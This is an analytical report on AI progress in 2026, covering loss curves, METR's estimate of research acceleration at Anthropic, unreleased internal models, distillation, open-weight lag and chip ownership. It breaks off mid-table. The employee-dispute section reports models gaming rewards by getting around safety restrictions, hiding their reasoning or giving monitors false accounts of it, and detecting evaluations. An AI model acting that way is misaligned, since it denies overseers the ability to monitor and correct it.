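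Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training computation instead of dates, to show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) discusses doubts about the measurements. OpenAI used only a little test data, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the change would make progress in the slow years look slower than it was.

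### What loss leaves out

Pachocki wants each AI company to pace itself by promising not to go below an agreed loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only how well a model predicts text after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code.

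A limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Lorica (2026) reports both objections in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and notes that similar loss can hide a large difference in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

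Open-weight models show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose base versions had equal loss and found that later ones scored higher. At a fixed loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

Kaplan's objection about limits also affects how to read METR's factor of seven. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The factor compares a good year for pretraining with years when most progress came from elsewhere, so the acceleration in overall capability must have been much smaller.

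### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR has also studied overall capability from inside Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

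| Basis of estimate | Recent pace, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The overall judgement compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but accepted that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

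Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In August it wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible (*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

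The weakest part of the case is the claim that AI caused the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more chips for them, and that these chips account for much of the gain. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace through labour alone requires 3.5 times as much labour, but doubling both labour and chips is enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is then less than half. Each generation of models would still speed up the development of the next, but partly by leading to chip purchases, which a government could restrict.

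In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress that doesn't depend on AI models helping to build their successors. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models sped up in the same way in late 2025, perhaps because the company was getting the same benefit from the same method. Epoch AI supports the claim about 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, where it reports that the best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and links the change to reasoning models. Nobody credited that earlier speed-up to AI agents, which were too weak at the time to have caused it.

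In *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI tracks how much its staff use agents, what that use costs compared with human labour, where researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Most of these are measures of activity, and a laboratory can run many more experiments without learning much more.

Some of OpenAI's data suggests that agents are much less capable at real research than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task models can finish with 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google found. The length also grew more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts had predicted. These results are consistent with METR's finding of rapid progress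 on well-specified tasks, because real research is messier than a benchmark. But they make that progress weaker evidence that models can do the research needed to produce a successor.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace cannot show whether the acceleration will compound. Under the growth equation with any positive exponent, the next doubling should take half as long as the last. But if a new training method or a backlog of ideas caused the doubling, the pace should settle at its new level. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its conclusions, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

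Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders need those details to judge whether learning is compounding from one generation of models to the next, but a competitor could also use them to catch up.

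## Models that laboratories use but the public cannot

Anthropic's researchers can work with the company's newest models months before customers can. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first used internally and then shared with selected organisations. It later released a version with safeguards to the public.

### The release of Mythos

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who gained access |
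|---|---|---|
| February | Mythos | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Paying customers generally |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: approved organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: everyone. Mythos: approved organisations |

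The February date comes from Patel's August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had revealed it. In a leaked draft announcement, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company planned to give organisations that defend software a head start, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

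The launch partners named in *Project Glasswing* (2026) included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many of the partners had already used Anthropic's model, Mythos Preview, for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release the model to the public, because it first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

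Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable* describes as a "Mythos-level model", followed nine weeks later. It had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, so the two probably share a base model and differ in their later training.

Since September, Fable and Mythos have been one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 was open only to members of trusted access programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). For version 5.2, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public therefore gets the model's general abilities but not its full abilities in two dangerous subjects. OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra at first. It said the model's cyber abilities had reached a "critical" threshold (Axios, *OpenAI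 gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

The price fell too. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens once their free credits ran out, while Fable 5.2 costs $8.

### Three unreleased models

On 4 December Kaplan published data on Anthropic's models, including three that the company has not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

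| Model | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Released | 169.9 |
| August model | Internal | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Released | 177.4 |
| September model | Internal | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Released | 179.4 |
| November model | Internal | 186.3 |

The November model, the strongest Anthropic uses internally, scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best model the public can use. Anthropic's best released score rose 9.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, the public would catch up in a little over three and a half months, close to the four months it waited for Mythos. The September model had already outscored Fable 5.2, so the newest model customers could buy in November was weaker than one Anthropic had built two months earlier.

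The size of the gap is uncertain. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) compared it to the step from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. But a reader replied that Anthropic's documentation lists a score of 177.12 for Mythos 5.2, although it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have weighted the benchmarks differently. The discrepancy of 2.3 points is a third of the gap, so it is safer to compare scores only within Kaplan's data. The index also does not show which tasks the November model can do that Fable 5.2 cannot.

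Anthropic may never sell some of its internal models. Axios reported that in August the company said it had no current plans to release "Model 2", one of the two models its staff were using heavily. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. The reason matters because better safeguards might remove a danger, but a company will want to keep its best research tool from competitors for as long as it has any.

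### What early access can be worth

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July, describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found a weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had been reviewing it for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, would make the attack 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

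Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and probably prevented some. If only one government had had such a model, it could have kept the attack secret until banks adopted HAWK, and then forged their signatures. The example is imperfect because Fable 5 had been public for seven weeks when Anthropic announced the result, though Fable's safeguards might have blocked this kind of work.

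In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* reports that the company's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The startup, though outside Anthropic, had early access to a model that most of the specialists who had worked on the problem presumably could not use.

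Anthropic's staff have also used early access for mathematics. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at the company used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years.

The people who made these discoveries published them, so everyone can build on the results. They would have had much less reason to publish a trading strategy or a better way to train AI. It is also unclear how much the unreleased models mattered. To find out, someone would have to give a public model the same problem and budget.

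### The dispute among employees

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for her article, which Axios published on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

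The sources raised two main concerns. The first is that reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Cursor's engineers dealt with a mild form of this when Composer learned to issue broken commands. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Safety researchers have relied on reading that reasoning to catch a model before it does something harmful.

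One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies, so that customers might get products built with the models but never use the models directly. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its weights from theft.

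Mills's two dozen sources were anonymous, and they are too few to establish how common their view is at companies with thousands of employees. Kaplan's data gives some reason to doubt that stronger models are always harder to align. In automated tests of four recent models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. Kaplan considers this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. The tests also covered only released models, and the employees are worried about unreleased ones.

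Anthropic's reply is right that keeping a model internal gives only limited protection. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still do harm while staff test it or use it for their work, and they will probably give a strong research model more freedom than a chatbot. Amodei has suggested waiting several days before using a new internal model for AI research, to leave time for tests. That would address the danger more directly than deciding whether to sell the model.

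### Time for defenders

The best argument for restricting access is what Mythos Preview found. Anthropic reported that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. By early June, the first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

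If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. The restricted programme also helped people who were not in it, because a repair to Linux protects everyone who installs it. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets the company prove it knew of the flaw without revealing it to attackers.

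But a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair, and 10,000 discoveries could be far more than the maintainers of free software can handle in nine weeks. A longer delay would have given them more time, though each extra month would have helped less. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every month, a quarter are left after two months and about 6% after four. Waiting another two months would repair less than another 5% of the original flaws, while everyone without access would still be unable to use the model for other purposes. This favours a delay of months over keeping a model private indefinitely. It also favours the current arrangement, in which Anthropic restricts the dangerous subjects and releases the rest, provided that the safeguards work.

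### What outsiders lose

Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was useful for more than security work. Most of the launch partners were large American technology companies. Their smaller competitors had to wait for Fable 5, and a hospital that wrote its own software could not use the best tool available to search it for flaws unless Anthropic gave the hospital access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects, which would take some of these choices away from the company.

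Outsiders also have trouble finding out what an internal model can do, though they can learn something without a public release. On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and safety, although most readers could not use the model. Kaplan's data is another useful disclosure. But Anthropic decides what to disclose and when. Its August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and in November the company redacted much of METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research pace. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

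Laws that depend on the size of a training run may miss some of these models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, some far less, according to 机器之心. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

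Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare, because a school changing its exams or a government protecting its computers can plan only for abilities it knows about. In November, the models available to the public were about three and a half months behind Anthropic's, which is a short time for a school or a legislature. If progress speeds up, the same delay will mean a larger difference in ability.

### Pressure to release sooner

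Delaying a model's release loses a company sales but does little to slow the model's improvement, because today's models learn hardly anything from customers after release. Patel argues that continual learning would change this. If models improved mainly through use, Anthropic would have missed four months of learning from customers while it held back Mythos. A competitor could release a weaker model earlier and overtake Anthropic with the experience that model gained.

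The public would then get strong models sooner, but defenders would have less time to repair software and developers would have less time to test. Companies could reduce the pressure to release early by learning from a restricted group of users first. The 200 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview by June could have supplied a lot of varied work, though far less than millions of customers.

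Patel's prediction also depends on which lessons matter most. Hospitals and law firms can teach a model things that Anthropic's staff cannot. But an AI company learns how to build better AI mainly from its own research, where it already uses its strongest models heavily. If those lessons matter most, the company could keep its best model private for a long time without falling behind.

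## Whether a lead lasts: user data, distillation and open weights

A company with the best model can lose its lead if rivals copy what the model does, or extend it if customers' use keeps improving the model. Competition between American AI laboratories and the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights is the best available case for comparing these two effects, but so far it has provided much more evidence about copying than about learning from customers.

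The case for a growing lead is that use improves the best model, which then attracts more use, a loop Patel described in his August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expects laboratories to compete for this use by subsidising customers who let the model train on their sessions, much as Google offers search for free.

### How much a larger share of use is worth

Suppose two companies' models improve with the logarithm of their total use so far, so that each doubling of use adds the same amount of quality. If one company has had 60% of all use and the other 40%, the gap between them is

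ln 60 − ln 40 = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

When both companies have had ten times as much use, the gap is still 0.41, because ln 600 − ln 400 is also ln 1.5. The leader pulls away only if its better quality wins it a larger share of use. If total use is split 80% to 20%, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap takes a while to grow that large because past use still counts. If the companies split their first 100 million sessions 60 to 40 and the next 100 million 80 to 20, their totals are 140 million and 60 million, and the gap is 0.85.

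On the same figures, if total use doubles every year, the smaller company reaches the leader's present quality in seven months with a 60 to 40 split and in two years with an 80 to 20 split.

Other learning curves give very different results. The units in this table differ from row to row, so only the change along each row matters.

| How quality depends on use | Gap at 60 against 40 | Gap at 600 against 400 |
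|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 20 | 200 |
| Logarithm of use | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Approaches a ceiling of 1, as 1 − e^(−use/50) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

Patel himself guesses that a millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had not, which suggests that one of the lower two rows applies. If so, his prediction depends on customers leaving a slightly worse model for a slightly better one.

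In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model competition between firms whose products improve with customer data. They distinguish across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from different customers, from within-user learning, in which the product improves for a customer as that customer keeps using it. In their model, the leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curves, whether one firm learns more than another from the same data, how much data each firm already has, and what customers believe. Beliefs matter because customers who expect the leader to improve fastest have a reason to join it now, and their data then helps it improve.

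Hagiu and Wright are sceptical that data usually protects a leader. In *Data-enabled learning* they argue that feedback from data is generally weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those that draw people to the same messaging service, and less likely to lock customers in. They also warn that forcing a leader to share its data can hurt customers. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, published before ChatGPT, they wrote that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers". A model that learned whole jobs from its users might be an exception, but nobody has shown that such a model exists.

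### Lock-in can work against the leader

Patel notes that changing AI suppliers costs almost nothing today. He can start a software project with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. He contrasts this with cloud computing, where switching suppliers is slow and expensive and suppliers earn high margins. He expects that continual learning would make AI more like cloud computing.

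This would protect every supplier with customers, including the weaker ones. A hospital that had spent a year training the second-best AI would lose that year of training if it switched to the best. Lock-in would therefore tend to preserve a 60 to 40 split, while Patel's other mechanism depends on customers moving until the split reaches 80 to 20. The leader could still win most of the new customers, so it matters a great deal whether continual learning arrives before or after most businesses have chosen a supplier.

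Customers also have ways to avoid lock-in. They can take a file of notes to another supplier, though not a set of weights. Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Google's Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job. If such agents become common, Google could own the relationship with a customer even when Anthropic's model does the work, and the customer would then be locked in to the agent rather than the model.

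### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. This filtering is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The student then predicts the teacher's answer to each question token by token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely. Testing the student on new questions shows whether it has learned a method or memorised answers.

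AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams because they pay an American company for a difficult answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

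A student model learns some things better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with four versions of Qwen2.5 that learned from it. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, with AIME the harder of the two, and GPQA is a set of advanced science questions.

| Model | Weights active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
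| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Anyone who looked only at MATH would think distillation had copied nearly all of the teacher's ability.

Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a developer reach a given range of abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold, which is roughly what Chinese companies would need to offset their smaller computing budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Getting enough text is not a serious obstacle, since about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1 and MiniMax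 may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

### The dispute between the United States and China

The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed public accusation in September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies violated American companies' terms of use by extracting billions of tokens from their models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept distillation as a legitimate technique but call these campaigns the "core" of the six companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

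Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong.

They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot was promoting K3 at a Shanghai conference by 17 July, according to a photograph in Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, so Fable's answers probably affected mainly the last stages of K3's training. They could still have improved K3 a lot, but Moonshot must have had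 a strong model to begin with.

American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no specific commitments. Distillation is not illegal, and developers in other countries use it too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' output can be used to build competitors.

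The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These descriptions could both be accurate. If distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs by a factor of four, a company with a tenfold disadvantage in computing power still has to make up a factor of 2.5 by other means. Distillation would be the largest single contribution, but a company that relied on it alone would remain well behind.

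American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor did when it based Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Chinese companies publish these weights for others to use, so American firms can benefit from them without breaking anyone's terms.

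### How far behind open weights are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* presents several measurements of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate of the lag in cyber abilities by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| What the tests cover | Published | Lag |
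|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber abilities (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Assembling furniture from photographs (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber abilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that open models' lag in cyber capabilities, which had been six to ten months, had shrunk, while their general lag, as measured by Epoch AI, had grown slightly. Neither change is large enough to show that open models will soon catch up or fall too far behind to compete.

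Public tests probably make open models' lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be especially likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. According to Shen, Kimi K3, for example, scored 32.2% overall when British and American government institutes tested its cyber abilities in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

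The lag also grows and shrinks in cycles, as one laboratory jumps ahead and the others then reproduce what it did (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). On 23 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights. It scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Willison (2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the top.

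Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later. By December the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article gives Kimi's score as 46 to 47, so the index or test settings had probably changed, and this gap is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

A lag of several months hardly matters to many customers. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Patience argues that open models can limit what the leading companies charge without winning many customers, because those companies' customers can threaten to leave. American companies publish weights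 too. In October, three days after releasing a stronger closed model, Meta released an open one with 816 billion weights that runs on two desktop computers.

The spread of ability also increases the risk of misuse. AISI points out that this risk is irreversible once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, and that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but it would also leave the leading companies with more power over everyone else.

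### What distillation cannot copy

In distillation, a student model can learn only from the teacher's answers to questions someone has asked. Suppose a model had learned from thousands of hospitals which combinations of symptoms doctors tend to miss. A competitor could extract some of this by querying the model about patients, but it would have to know which cases to ask about, and it would never see the hospitals' records. If each hospital had its own version of the weights, outsiders could not query the model at all. Continual learning would therefore make distillation less effective in the subjects where private experience matters most.

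Competitors need access to a model to distil it. In May, open-weight models trailed released closed models by four months, and by November Anthropic's released models were about three and a half months behind its internal ones. If both lags held at the same time, the best open model would be seven or eight months behind the models Anthropic's own staff could use. If a laboratory stopped selling its frontier models, its competitors would lose the best models to distil from, though they could still use its older ones.

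Developers who rely on distillation also have to rebuild some training methods themselves. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce a model that reasons well in many settings, because such models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning. For that, a developer needs its own simulated tasks and enough chips to run them. The Shanghai researchers warned in their own paper that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

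These limits make it easier to follow a leader than to overtake one. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The leader cannot ignore competitors that close behind, though the gap has so far been too persistent to be an accident.

### Who owns the chips

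Computing power is harder to copy than a model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China and do not cover every owner, so 71% may be somewhat too high.

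The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each company's use in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI laboratory 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years.

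The leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks their share could grow much larger within a few years. If it does, other companies would find it harder to rent the chips they need. The leaders could also use more copies of their best models to do their own research, which Epoch AI thinks might widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

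For Chinese developers, the supply also depends on the US government, which announced further limits on their access to advanced chips on 16 November. EconoTimes reported later that month that the limits could lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. If that happens, the lag will probably grow, no matter how much the company distils.

A company that downloads published weights still needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and running thousands of copies would take far more chips. Most businesses would have to rent them from a cloud company. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that all three develop large AI models of their own.

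## Who would receive the income: Trammell and Patel's forecast

Most people live mainly on wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will eventually make ownership, rather than work, the source of nearly all income. They do not say when this will happen. Trammell is an economist at Stanford University, and Patel wrote the essays on how AI might learn that are discussed throughout this report.

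Trammell and Patel start from an argument the economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. He argued that rich families save more of their income than poor ones and earn higher returns, so inequality grows from one generation to the next unless a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital, meaning everything productive other than labour, has needed workers to use it, and a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated machines, each machine earned less and each worker became more valuable.

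Full automation would end this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world with abundant capital in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not need them. Owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers, and their share of total income would approach 100%.

### How easily machines replace workers

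The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, *σ* is about 2. In the standard formula,

capital's share of income = *aK*^*ρ* / (*aK*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour, and *a* is capital's share when the two are equal. Suppose *a* is 40%, the top of the historical range for rich countries, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With *σ* at 2, *ρ* is 0.5 and capital's share becomes 4/(4 + 0.6), or 87%. With *σ* at 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the share falls to 0.004/0.604, which is under 1%. The same production function also gives total income and wages:

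| *σ* | Capital's share | Total income, as a multiple of the start | Wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
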